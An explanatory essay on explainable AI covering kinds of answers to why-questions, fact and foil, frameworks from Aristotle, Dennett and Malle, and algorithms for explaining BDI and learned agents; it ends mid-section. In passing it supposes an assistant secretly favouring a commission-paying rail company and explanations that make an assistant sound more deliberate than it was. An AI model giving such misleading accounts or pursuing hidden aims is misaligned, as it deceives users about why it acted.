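# What kinds of explanation AI systems should give in answer to why-questions

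## The kinds of answer a why-question can take

When an AI system recommends a treatment, turns down a loan or books a train, the person affected may ask it why. Several different replies can be correct. The system can describe the computation that ran, state its goal, or cite a rule or past experience. Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Its researchers have mostly relied on their intuitions about which replies are good, as Miller complained in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a review that drew on more than 250 social science publications. Philosophers and psychologists have studied explanation for much longer, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

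In that vocabulary, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and a why-question is a request to explain something the asker takes as given. Miller, following the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, splits a why-question into the word "why" and a yes-or-no question. For example, "Why did they leave?" contains "Did they leave?", and the asker assumes they did. If they did not, there is nothing to explain, so the only useful reply is to correct the assumption.

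Take an invented case. An AI assistant arranges a consultant's travel, and she has a meeting at 10:00 in another city. The 7:10 train arrives at 8:45 and the 8:00 arrives at 9:35. The assistant books the 7:10. The consultant, who would have liked the extra fifty minutes in bed, asks why. Any of these replies might be true:

- A mechanistic explanation cites the physical or computational events that produced the booking. The software gave every train a score, the 7:10 scored highest, and the software books the highest scorer.
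- A reason explanation cites the beliefs, goals or preferences in whose light the assistant acted. It wanted her to be on time and believed that the 8:00 might make her late.
- A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the outcome to differ. Had the meeting begun at 11:00, the assistant would have booked the 8:00.
- An answer from habit: she always takes the 7:10.
- An answer from statistics: the 8:00 arrived at least 20 minutes late on 12 of the last 40 weekdays.
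- An answer from authority: company travel policy requires staff to arrive an hour before any meeting.

Answers based on habit, statistics or authority appeal to experience or a source rather than to a mechanism or a purpose. Any of the three can be called an "empirical ground". Reason explanations belong to folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can literally have any of these, but people already talk about machines this way.

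### Fact and foil

The consultant wants to know why the assistant booked the 7:10 train rather than the 8:00, though her question doesn't mention the 8:00. She already knows why it booked a train. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the thing that happened the "fact" and the alternative the asker has in mind the "foil".

An answer that is good for one foil can be useless for another. "The meeting starts at 10:00" explains why the assistant chose the 7:10 train over one at noon, but not why it chose the 7:10 over the 8:00, which also arrives before ten. A good answer picks out a difference between the fact and the foil. Lipton therefore thought a contrast sensible only when the two have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out.

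Whether an explanation is true sometimes seems to depend on the foil. *Contrastive Explanation* (2012) gives the example of explaining that Adam ate the apple because he was hungry. This may well be right as an account of why he ate the apple rather than giving it back to Eve, but it is wrong as an account of why he ate the apple rather than the pear if he was so hungry that he would have eaten whatever Eve handed him first.

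A foil also makes an explanation easier to give. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. To explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" and not "spider", the explainer only has to mention the six legs. Without a foil, the explainer would have to go through all the features, since bees and flies have six legs too.

Most of the writers in Miller's review hold that every why-question has a foil, stated or not. The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber disagree. They think people sometimes ask about a plain fact, typically because they are curious how it fits into the world, and that the proper answer is then an unbroken causal story. They also sort contrasts into three kinds by what varies, and all three could come up with the train. The consultant may ask why she got the 7:10 rather than the 8:00, why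 she got the 7:10 while a colleague got the 8:00, or why she got the 7:10 this week and the 8:00 last week. A punctuality record might answer the first question but not help with the other two, if the record was the same for her colleague and last week. Often she will just ask "why?", and the listener has to work out the foil.

A foil is easy to confuse with a counterfactual. A foil is a different outcome, such as a ticket for the 8:00. When philosophers use counterfactuals to analyse causation, they suppose a different cause, such as a meeting at 11:00, and ask what outcome would have followed.

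### Explaining, justifying and giving evidence

Someone who asks "Why did you do that?" may want to know how a decision was reached or may want to hear it defended. Miller adopts a distinction from the computer scientists Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton, in which a justification shows why a decision is good and need not describe how it was reached. Suppose the booking software chose the 7:10 without access to the company's travel policy. The policy still justifies the choice, since the 8:00 would have broken the policy, but it would be false to say that the software chose the 7:10 because of it.

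Philosophers make the same distinction for human action, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates it with a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for a finance minister to introduce it, meaning that it counts in favour of doing so. It may also be her motivating reason, the consideration that guides her. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. Reducing obesity would still be just as good a reason for the tax, but it would not explain why she introduced it.

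Othello's case shows that we need more than two kinds of reason. He kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. Nothing favours the killing, because she has been faithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, and the fact that he believes in it explains the act. Machines often act on false information too. If a faulty timetable feed lists the 8:00 as cancelled, a good answer to the consultant is "because the timetable listed it as cancelled", not "because the 8:00 was cancelled".

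Giving evidence that something is true is different from explaining why it is true. "The 8:00 is late because a signal failed" explains the delay, whereas "The 8:00 is late, because the departures board shows it" only gives evidence of the delay. Miller imagines a dialogue in which a user asks the picture-sorting program how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". That reasonably answers where the belief came from, but it wouldn't explain why spiders have eight legs.

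Empirical grounds cause most of the confusion here, because the same statement can be evidence for a claim, justify an action and explain why the action was taken. The punctuality record is evidence that the 8:00 train is risky, and it justifies taking an earlier one. It explains the booking only if it influenced that booking.

### Aristotle, Dennett and Malle

The oldest classification still in use is Aristotle's. He held that "why?" has four kinds of answer. English translations call them causes, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* suggests thinking of each as a type of explanation. For a bronze statue, the material cause is the bronze and the formal cause is the shape that makes it a statue. The efficient cause is the source of the change, which for Aristotle is the art of bronze-casting more than the artisan who has mastered it. The final cause is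 the purpose of the melting and pouring, which is the finished statue. In Miller's example of the same scheme, a pen contains ink because its material keeps the ink from leaking out (material), because it is a pen and pens contain ink (formal), because somebody filled it (efficient), and because pens are for writing (final).

Explanations by purpose are also called teleological, and Aristotle's version of them does not require a mind. On his account, front teeth grow sharp for biting and molars grow broad for chewing, without anyone wanting them to. One can therefore cite what a booking assistant is for without attributing desires to it.

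Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, made a slightly different classification, of the ways a person can predict what a thing will do. Taking the physical stance means working from the thing's actual state and the laws of nature. For a computer playing chess, this calculation would be enormous but possible in principle, according to *The Intentional Stance*, a Lancaster University course page. Taking the design stance means relying on what the thing is designed to do. McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, repeats Dennett's example of a traveller who sets the alarm clock in a motel room and wakes on time without thinking about how the clock works. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, as most people do when they play chess against a computer.

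Dennett also noticed that "why" has two senses, "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, and it makes no sense to ask what for, whereas ball bearings are round because their designers needed them to be. For a machine, both senses often apply at once. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) describes a household robot that goes to the pantry for a cold drink when its owner expected it to go to the refrigerator. Asked why, it could reply that the owner's younger brother drank the cold one that morning (how come), or that this way a cold drink will be left for the owner's outing later (what for).

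In *Folk Theory of Mind*, the psychologist Malle (2005) found that ordinary people explaining behaviour first decide whether it was intentional, and he distinguished four modes of explanation. The human examples in the list below are his.

- Causes explain behaviour that nobody intended. She was nervous because she really wanted to win the game. Or: the assistant booked the 7:10 because a fault hid the 8:00 from its search results.
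- Reasons are the beliefs, desires and valuings in whose light an agent forms an intention. She bought milk because she wanted to make a cake. Or: the assistant booked the 7:10 because it wanted the consultant to be on time.
- The causal history of reasons covers whatever lay behind the reasons without being one of them. Anne invited Ben to dinner because she is friendly. Or: the assistant booked the 7:10 because its developers trained it on the bookings of cautious travellers.
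- Enabling factors explain how an intended action could succeed. She hit her free throws because she had practised all week. Or: the assistant got a seat on the 7:10 because it could log in to the company's booking account.

The nervous player and the woman buying milk both want something, but only the woman acts on her desire. A desire can therefore be a reason or a mere cause, depending on whether the agent took it into account. Knobe and Malle offer a simple test, using the example of Jessie, a mother who punishes her son. She might well have thought "my son broke the window, therefore I should punish him", but hardly "I am a tyrant, therefore I should punish him". Her tyrannical character may still have led to the punishment, and it belongs to the causal history of her reasons.

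Whether people explain a behaviour with causes or reasons depends mostly on whether they judge it intentional. When Malle had people rate how intentional each of 20 behaviours was, the ratings had a correlation of at least 0.90 with whether explainers gave causes or reasons. When people see a behaviour as intentional, about 80% of their explanations give reasons. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf want robots to follow the same practice, giving reasons for what they do intentionally and causes for what they do by accident.

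### How the classifications line up

Applied to the train, the schemes overlap only roughly.

| Answer to "why the 7:10?" | Aristotle | Dennett | Malle |
|---|---|---|---|
| These circuits passed through these states | Material and efficient | Physical stance | Cause |
| The software books the train with the highest score | Efficient | Design stance | Cause, or causal history of reasons |
| The assistant is there to get travellers to meetings on time | Final | Design stance | Causal history of reasons |
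| It wanted her there by 10:00 and believed the 8:00 might be late | Final | Intentional stance | Reason |
| It could log in to the booking account | Efficient | Design stance | Enabling factor |

Aristotle's final cause covers both design and intention, which Dennett separates. In Malle's scheme, the software's score is a cause if the listener regards the booking as an accident of programming, but background to the assistant's reasons if the listener regards it as a deliberate choice. Counterfactual explanations have no row of their own, because one can imagine a change in anything, from a voltage to a goal. Empirical grounds have no row either, because they can be either reasons or causal history. The travel policy is part of the assistant's reasons if the assistant took it into account, while years of 7:10 bookings are causal history if they merely shaped the software during training.

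No classification is standard. Miller also lists the vision scientist David Marr's levels (computational, representational and hardware) and Alex Kass and David Leake's division of explanations into intentional, material and social. He advises builders of explainable systems to adopt one of these schemes or some other sensible one. Psychologists have not agreed on a classification either. The theory of everyday explanation in *How people explain their own and others' behavior* (2015) has seven categories, among them goals, dispositions and temporary states such as emotions.

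The terms are as unsettled as the schemes. Aristotle's "causes" include purposes, whereas Malle's exclude reasons. Malle's standard example of a reason is a desire, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "motivating reason" only for the considerations an agent responds to, which excludes desires and goals. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the reasons people act on are causes of what they do. Someone may have two reasons to vacuum early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, and yet act on only one of them. On Davidson's view, that one is her reason because it caused her to vacuum. Others dispute the theory, but the example shows that explaining a decision by the most respectable reason available risks citing one the person didn't act on.

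Several kinds of explanation can be true of the same thing. Bronze, shape, craft and purpose all help explain a single statue. Similarly, the booking software may subtract points from a train for past delays because its developers wanted travellers to arrive on time. The punctuality record, the score and the purpose would then describe the same process at different levels, and an assistant could truthfully give the consultant any of them. Which one would help her depends on what she was asking.

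## Working out which why-question has been asked

The consultant in the train example may type only "Why the 7:10?" Before choosing an answer, the assistant has to work out what she wants to know, and her question could mean at least five things.

| What she may be asking | An answer that meets it |
|---|---|
| How did this come about? | The software scored every train and booked the one with the highest score. |
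| What is it for? | To get you to the meeting with time to spare. |
| Why this and not that? | The 8:00 was at least 20 minutes late on 12 of the last 40 weekdays. |
| Was it right? | Yes. Company policy requires you to arrive an hour before a meeting, and the 8:00 gets in at 9:35. |
| Should I believe it (that the 8:00 is unreliable)? | The delay figures come from the rail operator's own records for the past eight weeks. |

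These answers are poor substitutes for one another. If she has to defend the ticket to her manager, even an accurate description of the scoring won't help her. If she doubts the delay figures, repeating them won't settle her doubt.

The subject matter often shows which question is meant. Dennett's example, "Why are planets round?", can only sensibly mean "how come?" A booking made by software has both a cause and a purpose, so a listener who is asked why it was made needs other clues.

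### What people take "why" to mean

Psychologists have often reported that people like explanations that give a purpose. In Scientific American's *Why We Wonder Why*, Tania Lombrozo writes that people would often rather hear that a cup's handle lets you lift the cup without burning your fingers than hear how the factory made it. Deborah Kelemen found that children extend this preference to nature, preferring to hear that rocks are pointy "so that animals won't sit on them and smash them". Even trained physicists fall back on purposes when they have to answer quickly. Some researchers concluded that thinking in purposes is a default that gets in the way of science, and perhaps a sign that people intuitively see the world as designed.

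Joo, Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Implicit questions shape information preferences*, proposed a simpler interpretation, that people may prefer purposes because they understand "why" as a request for one. They ran three online experiments, each with 100 American adults, using twelve items adapted from Kelemen's: four about animals, four about artifacts and four about non-living natural things such as rocks.

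In the first experiment, participants read a question such as "Why does the mononykus have such a long tail?" (the mononykus was a dinosaur) and chose whether the asker wanted to know how the tail became long or what its purpose is. Participants chose the purpose 86% of the time for animals and 95% of the time for artifacts. For things like rocks, they chose the "how" option 87% of the time.

The second experiment reversed the task. Participants saw an explanation and wrote a question that might have led to it, without using the word "why". Mechanistic explanations tended to draw "how" questions and teleological ones "purpose" questions, but the match was loose. On a scale from −6 (only "how" questions) to 6 (only "purpose" questions), mechanistic explanations averaged −1.74 and teleological ones 1.42.

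In the third experiment, participants were given no why-questions or explanations and were asked only whether they would rather have the "how" or the "purpose" question answered. They chose "purpose" 75% of the time for animals and 92% for artifacts, and "how" 80% of the time for non-living things. Adults' preferences among finished explanations follow the same pattern.

When someone picks a purpose over a mechanism, their choice may show more about which question they heard than about what they think a good explanation is. In a follow-up with 880 people that supports this, *Understanding "Why"* (Joo, Yousif and Keil, 2022), people endorsed answers about purpose even when the answers were explicitly non-causal, provided they addressed a question about purpose that the listener had in mind. But the 2020 experiments can't show whether the interpretation or the preference comes first. People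 might hear "why" as a request for a purpose because they are already drawn to purposes.

A designer also can't conclude that users of software always want purposes, even though software is an artifact. The survey items were standing features, like the holes in a baking tool, whereas the consultant is asking about a single decision. Ordinary conversation may also differ from a survey with two options. *Why things happen* reports on interviews over two weeks with Mexican-descent mothers about the questions their preschool children had asked. Most of the questions could have been asking for either a cause or a purpose, and the mothers generally answered with causes.

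### Choosing a cause the listener can use

Even when the asker clearly wants a cause, there are usually too many causes to list. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson imagined a fatal road accident. A physician attributes the death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brake and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the bend. All of them may be right. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, think these people are describing parts of one causal story, and that each picks the part their audience can use, such as the negligence for a jury that has to decide about the driver, or the defective brake for engineers who have to design the next one.

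Their account turns this idea into a calculation about a speaker, Alice, and a listener, Bob. Bob knows that something happened and asks why. He has several causal stories in mind, each with some probability. "Because of X" is true in a story if X is one of the causes there. On hearing an answer, a listener who takes it literally discards the stories in which it is false and rescales the rest (∝ means "is proportional to"):

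P(story | answer) ∝ P(story) × (1 if the answer is true in that story, 0 if not)

Bob also has something to decide, and each action brings him a certain reward in each story. He leans towards the action with the highest expected reward:

P(action | answer) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of the action, given the answer)

The number β measures how reliable he is. At zero he chooses at random, and as β grows he comes closer to always taking the best action. Alice knows the true story, so she can work out how well Bob will do after each answer:

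U(answer) = the sum, over all actions, of P(action | answer) × the action's reward in the true story

She then leans towards useful answers, minus the effort of saying and understanding them. Her β can differ from Bob's:

P(Alice gives the answer) ∝ exp(β × [U(answer) − cost(answer)])

A more sophisticated Bob also considers why Alice said what she did. He weights each story by the chance that she would have given that answer if the story were true:

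P(story | answer) ∝ P(story) × P(Alice gives the answer, if that story is true)

Suppose Bob was late to meet Charlie, forgot Charlie's birthday last week, and asks Alice why Charlie is cross. If Alice answers "Because you were late", she tells Bob nothing he didn't know, but he can infer that the birthday doesn't matter, since she would otherwise have mentioned it. The goodness of an explanation is how much it raises Bob's expected reward, counting what he infers from what Alice leaves out.

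Harding and colleagues illustrate the account with a house fire. Bob knows that the house had a thatched roof and that there was a drought, but not which of these leads to fires. He gives equal probability to four possibilities: the roof alone caused the fire, the drought alone did, both were needed, or either would have been enough. His own roof is thatched, and he is wondering whether to replace it. Replacing it is worth 0. Keeping it is worth −1 if thatch causes fires and 1 if it doesn't. In fact, both were needed, so he should replace his roof. With β set to 1, a literal-minded Bob behaves as follows.

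| What Bob hears | Story he discards | Expected reward for keeping the roof | Chance that he replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | −0.50 | 62% |
| "Because the roof was thatched" | Drought alone | −1.00 | 73% |
| "Because there was a drought" | Roof alone | −0.33 | 58% |

The 73% comes from exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(−1)), or 1 / 1.37. Both answers are true, and they are equally informative because each eliminates one of four equally likely stories. But the roof answer is more useful, with a U of −0.27 against −0.42 for the drought. If Alice's β is 10 and both answers take the same effort to give, she will mention the roof about 82% of the time. Hearing about the drought even leaves Bob slightly worse off than hearing nothing, for which U is −0.38, because it removes a story in which thatch is dangerous. The answers differ in usefulness only because Bob is fallible. If he always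 took the action with the higher expected reward, he would replace the roof whatever he heard.

Alice may not know what Bob has to decide. If she can list the possibilities, she can weight each by its importance. Suppose Bob is as likely to be thinking of moving somewhere wetter as to be deciding about a roof, and a useful answer would help him equally with either decision. Then drought and the roof are equally good answers, until she learns that he already knows about droughts, which makes the roof the better answer.

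If she can't list the possibilities, Harding and colleagues suggest she imagine Bob trying to change the outcome in similar situations, and name the cause that would give him the best chance of succeeding. Suppose 10% of houses are thatched and droughts occur 60% of the time. If a fire requires both, changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought (60%), while changing the drought makes a difference only to thatched houses (10%), so she should mention the roof, the unusual cause. If either is enough, changing the roof makes a difference only when there is no drought (40%), while changing the drought makes a difference to every house that isn't thatched (90%), so she should mention the drought. Experiments have found the same pattern in what people say.

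The booking assistant should consider what the consultant might do next. It should mention the meeting's starting time if she can move the meeting, and the delay record if she is planning next week's trip. In *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) give some direct evidence that listeners respond to this. They found that people rated the same explanation higher when it suited the task they were doing.

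The account covers only some why-questions. It assumes that the question asks for causes, so the assistant can't use it to work out whether the consultant wanted a cause or a defence of the booking. Some people also ask why out of curiosity, with nothing to decide. *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, a shorter version of the work by Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, acknowledges that the framework doesn't yet cover such questions and that scientific questions are often of this kind.

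### Guess, ask, or answer twice

When someone asks why one thing happened and not another, the assistant also needs to identify the foil, which is the alternative the asker has in mind. The bank robber Willie Sutton supposedly got the foil wrong when someone asked why he robbed banks and he replied, "because that's where the money is". He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the asker probably wanted to know why he robbed at all.

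Guessing which question was meant takes the least effort, and *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) studies how people do it. About 200 Americans read 15 short scenes. In one, Frank wants cooler air, the air conditioning works better than the window, and Sally opens the window. One group of participants judged whether someone asking "Why did Sally open the window?" meant why Sally rather than Frank, why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, or why she used the window rather than the air conditioning. Of the three other groups, one judged what could happen next, one judged which alternative was closest to what happened, and one judged what could have happened instead.

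Judgments of what could have happened instead predicted the chosen foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for judgments of closeness and 0.58 for judgments of what could happen next. The order of events matters because, before anyone acts, a reader might expect Frank to do something, but once Sally has opened the window, the question is why she didn't use the air conditioning.

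An assistant can apply the same rule by looking for what was abnormal about the outcome and taking the normal alternative as the foil. If the consultant usually takes the 8:00, she is probably asking why she didn't get it this time. If she has taken the 7:10 every week for a year, the 8:00 is less likely to be the foil, and something else must have prompted the question, such as a meeting she thought had moved.

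Language models are worse than people at guessing the foil. Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same scenes to four models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 picked people's most common foil in 10 of the 15 scenes and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B in 12, while two much smaller models picked it in 6 and 5. Picking at random among the three options would average 5. The models had to reply with a single letter, with no room to reason, and stronger models have come out since, so a current chatbot may do better. The human benchmark is also uncertain, because the questioner was fictional and nobody could check what she meant. Still, Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask chatbots why-questions may need to state the foil themselves.

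If the user hasn't said what they expected instead, the assistant can ask, though this adds an exchange. "Were you expecting the 8:00?" is easier to answer than "What do you mean?" because the user can just say yes or no and doesn't have to find the words to explain.

Whether an assistant should ask which question the user meant depends on how often it guesses right and how much harm a wrong guess does. An assistant that guesses right two times out of three wastes the user's time in one case out of three, whereas asking takes a little time in every case. Asking is then worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as the extra question. A wrong answer about a train ticket probably doesn't, but one about a refused loan easily could, since the applicant may give up or fix the wrong thing. If the lender sends the refusal by letter, there is no chance to ask.

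Giving two short answers is a compromise. "It gets you there an hour ahead, as company policy requires. The 8:00 is also often late." The first sentence justifies the booking, and the second explains why it wasn't the 8:00. The user has more to read, which the communication-first account treats as a drawback, and neither point gets much detail. Two answers make sense when two readings of the question are about equally likely and each can be answered in a sentence. If the system gave five answers, the user would have to search for the relevant one.

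An assistant can usually tell that it has misread a why-question when the user asks again. Harding and colleagues describe Bob asking Alice why she is so tanned, and Alice replying that she has just been in Rome. If Bob already knew about Rome, or knows that it rained there all week, her reply doesn't answer his question. A user like Bob may repeat the question word for word or add the missing foil ("No, why not the 8:00?"). The assistant should then try a different reading of the question, because a longer version of the same answer will fail for the same reason. If the user asks "Why?" about the answer itself, they may have understood it and want evidence for it. Users who give up are harder to detect because they look the same in a log as users who were satisfied.

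## Building explanations from beliefs, goals and preferences

Once the assistant has worked out that the consultant wants its reasons for booking the 7:10, it has to find them. How hard this is depends on how the assistant works. Some programs keep explicit records of their beliefs and goals, and an explanation can draw on these. Others, such as a neural network that learned to book trains by trial and error, keep no such records, so someone has to infer their goals from their behaviour.

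### Programs that store their goals

A BDI agent is a program that computes its decisions from explicitly stored beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are its current information, its desires are the outcomes it is meant to bring about, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. Programmers often write such an agent as a collection of plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, give the example of a household robot with several plans for getting its owner a beer. Two of these plans apply when the robot is at the fridge. If it believes there is beer inside, it can open the fridge and take one, and if it believes there is none, it can order more. When the owner asks for a beer, the robot adopts the goal of getting one, discards the plans whose conditions its beliefs don't satisfy, and carries out one of the rest.

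A step in a plan can itself be a goal with plans of its own, so the whole program forms a goal tree, with the overall goal at the top and actions at the ends of the branches. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can do it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. Some goals require the agent to complete all the branches below them, while others require it to choose one.

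Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, describe Jo, an academic who is visiting another university and needs coffee. Jo is a person, but a BDI agent would choose in the same way, using this tree:

- Get coffee (choose one)
  - Get kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (do in order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one)
      - Take own card, if he has one
      - Borrow a colleague's card, if one is available
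    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get coffee from the machine
  - Get office coffee, if Ann is in her office (do in order)
    - Go to Ann's office, take a coffee pod, make coffee
  - Get shop coffee, if he has money (do in order)
    - Go to the shop, pay, get coffee

The kitchen coffee is free but bad, Ann's is free and good, and the shop's is very good but expensive. If Ann is in and Jo has money, his beliefs and his desire for coffee don't determine where he should go. Winikoff and colleagues therefore add a third element, which Malle calls a valuing, an attitude for or against an action or its outcome. In the program, a valuing ranks one option above another. The programmer can label each option with its quality, cost and distance, and specify which matters most. The program can then explain a ranking as well as report it, for instance by giving the reasons that the shop has the best coffee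 and that quality matters most.

Two surveys suggest that valuings are worth including. In the first, 109 people ranked five explanations of why someone got coffee where they did. The two they preferred either compared the options concretely or combined a valuing with beliefs. They ranked both above an explanation that gave only beliefs and one that gave a goal with the beliefs that made it achievable. The vague explanation "This is the best possible coffee available" came last, except among people who had been told that the coffee came from the shop, for whom it was informative. In the second survey, about a software assistant, the presence of a valuing predicted people's rankings better than the presence of a belief, a desire or an "in order to" clause.

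### From the tree to an answer

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives an algorithm for answering "Why did you do X?" using the goal tree and a record of the agent's actions. The algorithm collects three kinds of factors.

- **Desires** are the goals above X in the tree. The algorithm skips any goal that requires a choice of one branch, because the branch is more informative. "I wanted kitchen coffee" already implies "I wanted coffee".
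- **Beliefs** come from several places. The preconditions of X and of earlier actions must have held, though the algorithm leaves out those that the agent itself brought about on the way. (Jo has to be at the shop to buy coffee there, but walking to the shop takes care of that.) The conditions on the branches leading to X must also have held. Finally, wherever the agent had a choice, an alternative may have been unavailable because its condition failed.
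- **Valuings** cover the alternatives that were available but that the agent did not take. It must have ranked them lower.

The rules change slightly for some choices. If a program tries its options in a fixed order, the algorithm mentions only the earlier options that failed. If the options exclude one another, it mentions none of the other options.

Suppose Jo takes his own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. Ann is out, he has money, and he could have borrowed a colleague's card. The full answer to why he took his own card has six factors. The last column shows what happens to each factor when the question is why he took his own card rather than borrowing one.

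| Factor | Type | Kept when the foil is borrowing a card? |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | No, because a borrowed card would have served the same goal |
| I had my own card | Belief | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No, because either card makes this true |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No, because this only rules out office coffee |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Yes |
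| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No, because both cards lead to the kitchen |

To shorten the answer, the algorithm finds the point in the tree where the paths to the fact and the foil separate, which here is "Get a staff card". It drops the desires and conditions that the two paths share, along with any choice made higher in the tree. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, since someone who found an earlier action surprising would presumably have asked about that one. The shortened answer is "I had my own card, and I preferred it to a colleague's."

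The filter works less well when the paths separate near the top. Suppose the asker had expected Jo to set off for the shop. The decision point is now "Get coffee", and Winikoff's rules keep all six factors. These include Ann's absence, which has nothing to do with choosing the kitchen over the shop, and Jo's preference for his own card, which matters only once he has chosen the kitchen. A stricter filter would keep only the factors that affect the choice between the two options.

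If the asker names no foil, the algorithm considers every action that Jo could have taken to start down another branch. It keeps a factor if it would keep it for any of these foils. Going to the shop is one of them, so the answer to a plain "why?" also includes all six factors.

Winikoff measured how much the filter shortens explanations when the foil is known, using 1,000 randomly generated trees with at least 20 nodes each. The filter shortened longer explanations more. Once full explanations passed ten factors, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly constant. Random trees may not resemble the programs people write, but the filter also shortened explanations substantially for two existing trees, a lift controller and a logistics program.

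Davies and Esfandiari's Ex-Plan reaches similar answers from the agent's plans and its log, without a goal tree. To explain why the household robot ordered beer rather than taking one from the fridge, Ex-Plan finds the plan that produced the order and the most similar plan that would have produced the foil. It lists the conditions that only the foil's plan required, in this case beer in the fridge, and then searches the log backwards for the event that made this condition false. Winikoff's algorithm would answer that there was no beer in the fridge. Ex-Plan adds when the robot found out, which is useful to someone who saw beer there an hour earlier. However, the user has to name the foil, and because Ex-Plan has no valuings, it can't explain why the robot chose one plan if both were available.

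Explanations of this kind have an advantage over most of those in later sections because they cite the same beliefs and goals from which the program computes its decisions. They will be faithful if the records are complete, but the records aren't always complete. Some BDI languages let an agent derive one belief from others, and Davies and Esfandiari point out that a derived belief can change without leaving an entry in the log.

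### Belief, goal or both

Even after an answer is filtered, the system may have to choose between citing a belief and citing a goal. In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, Kopecka, Such and Luck use a goal tree to produce both kinds of answer for a domestic robot. When the robot prepares a meal, the belief answer is that it was close to the usual mealtime, while a goal answer would give the meal's purpose.

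Listeners can usually guess an agent's goal from its action because, as Kopecka and colleagues note following Malle, people tend to want similar things in similar situations. Beliefs are harder to guess because they depend on what the agent has noticed and how it thinks the world works. The consultant can probably guess that the assistant wanted her to be on time. She is much less likely to guess that it considered the 8:00 unreliable, so she learns more from being told the belief.

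Citing a belief also makes an agent look more deliberate, because it suggests that the agent considered its circumstances and the likely results of its actions, whereas wanting something takes little thought. People sometimes cite beliefs to make themselves or someone else look rational. A machine's designer could create the same impression, even unintentionally. For example, "I judged that the 8:00 was likely to be late" makes the assistant sound thoughtful, though it may have only subtracted five points from a score.

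Listeners can learn from a goal explanation which outcome the agent is pursuing, and this matters when they have doubts about the agent. Kopecka and colleagues expected people who were anxious about a robot to prefer goal explanations, which would let them check that it had no harmful aims. If the consultant suspects that the assistant favours a rail company that pays commission, she needs to hear about the assistant's goals, and a remark about delays won't reassure her.

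Listeners may fill in whatever an explanation leaves out. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, warn that people will often guess wrong, partly because they understand machines by analogy with humans. They describe a self-driving car that crashes after debris on its camera causes it to read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h. Someone told only that the car was speeding might conclude that it was in a hurry, as a human driver might have been.

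That people can usually guess goals is therefore a weaker reason for a machine to leave them out. A trading program's goal may be less obvious than a booking assistant's. Giving both the goal and the belief takes only a few words: "I wanted you there by ten, and the 8:00 is often late." In a survey of 468 people, Kopecka and colleagues found this combination the most useful overall. If there is room for only one, the belief is usually better when the listener already knows what the system is for, and the goal is usually better when the listener doesn't know or doesn't trust the system.

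### Inferring goals from behaviour

An agent that learned by trial and error has no goal tree from which to build an explanation. Its developers may know what they rewarded, but an outsider often doesn't, and the agent may have learned something other than what they rewarded. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to attribute intentions to such an agent just by watching it, and tests it on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions into pots and deliver the soup.

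The observer first chooses a simple vocabulary for describing situations, such as what the cook is holding, whether the soup is ready and which way the serving counter lies. The observer then counts how often each situation occurs, how often the agent takes each action in it and how often each other situation follows. The result is a policy graph, a network of situations connected by the probabilities of moving between them.

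The observer then guesses what the agent might want. Each hypothesised desire consists of a set of situations and an action that would fulfil the desire there. The desire to deliver soup, for instance, consists of all the situations in which the cook is holding soup and facing the counter, together with the action of handing it over. For each situation s and desire d, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues define the strength of the intention as

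I_d(s) = the sum, over all paths from s to a situation where d can be fulfilled, of P(path) × P(the agent then takes the fulfilling action)

Paths that fulfil the desire along the way don't count twice, so I_d(s) is the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire. The observer attributes the intention to the agent if this probability reaches a chosen level C, the commitment threshold:

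the agent intends d in s if I_d(s) ≥ C

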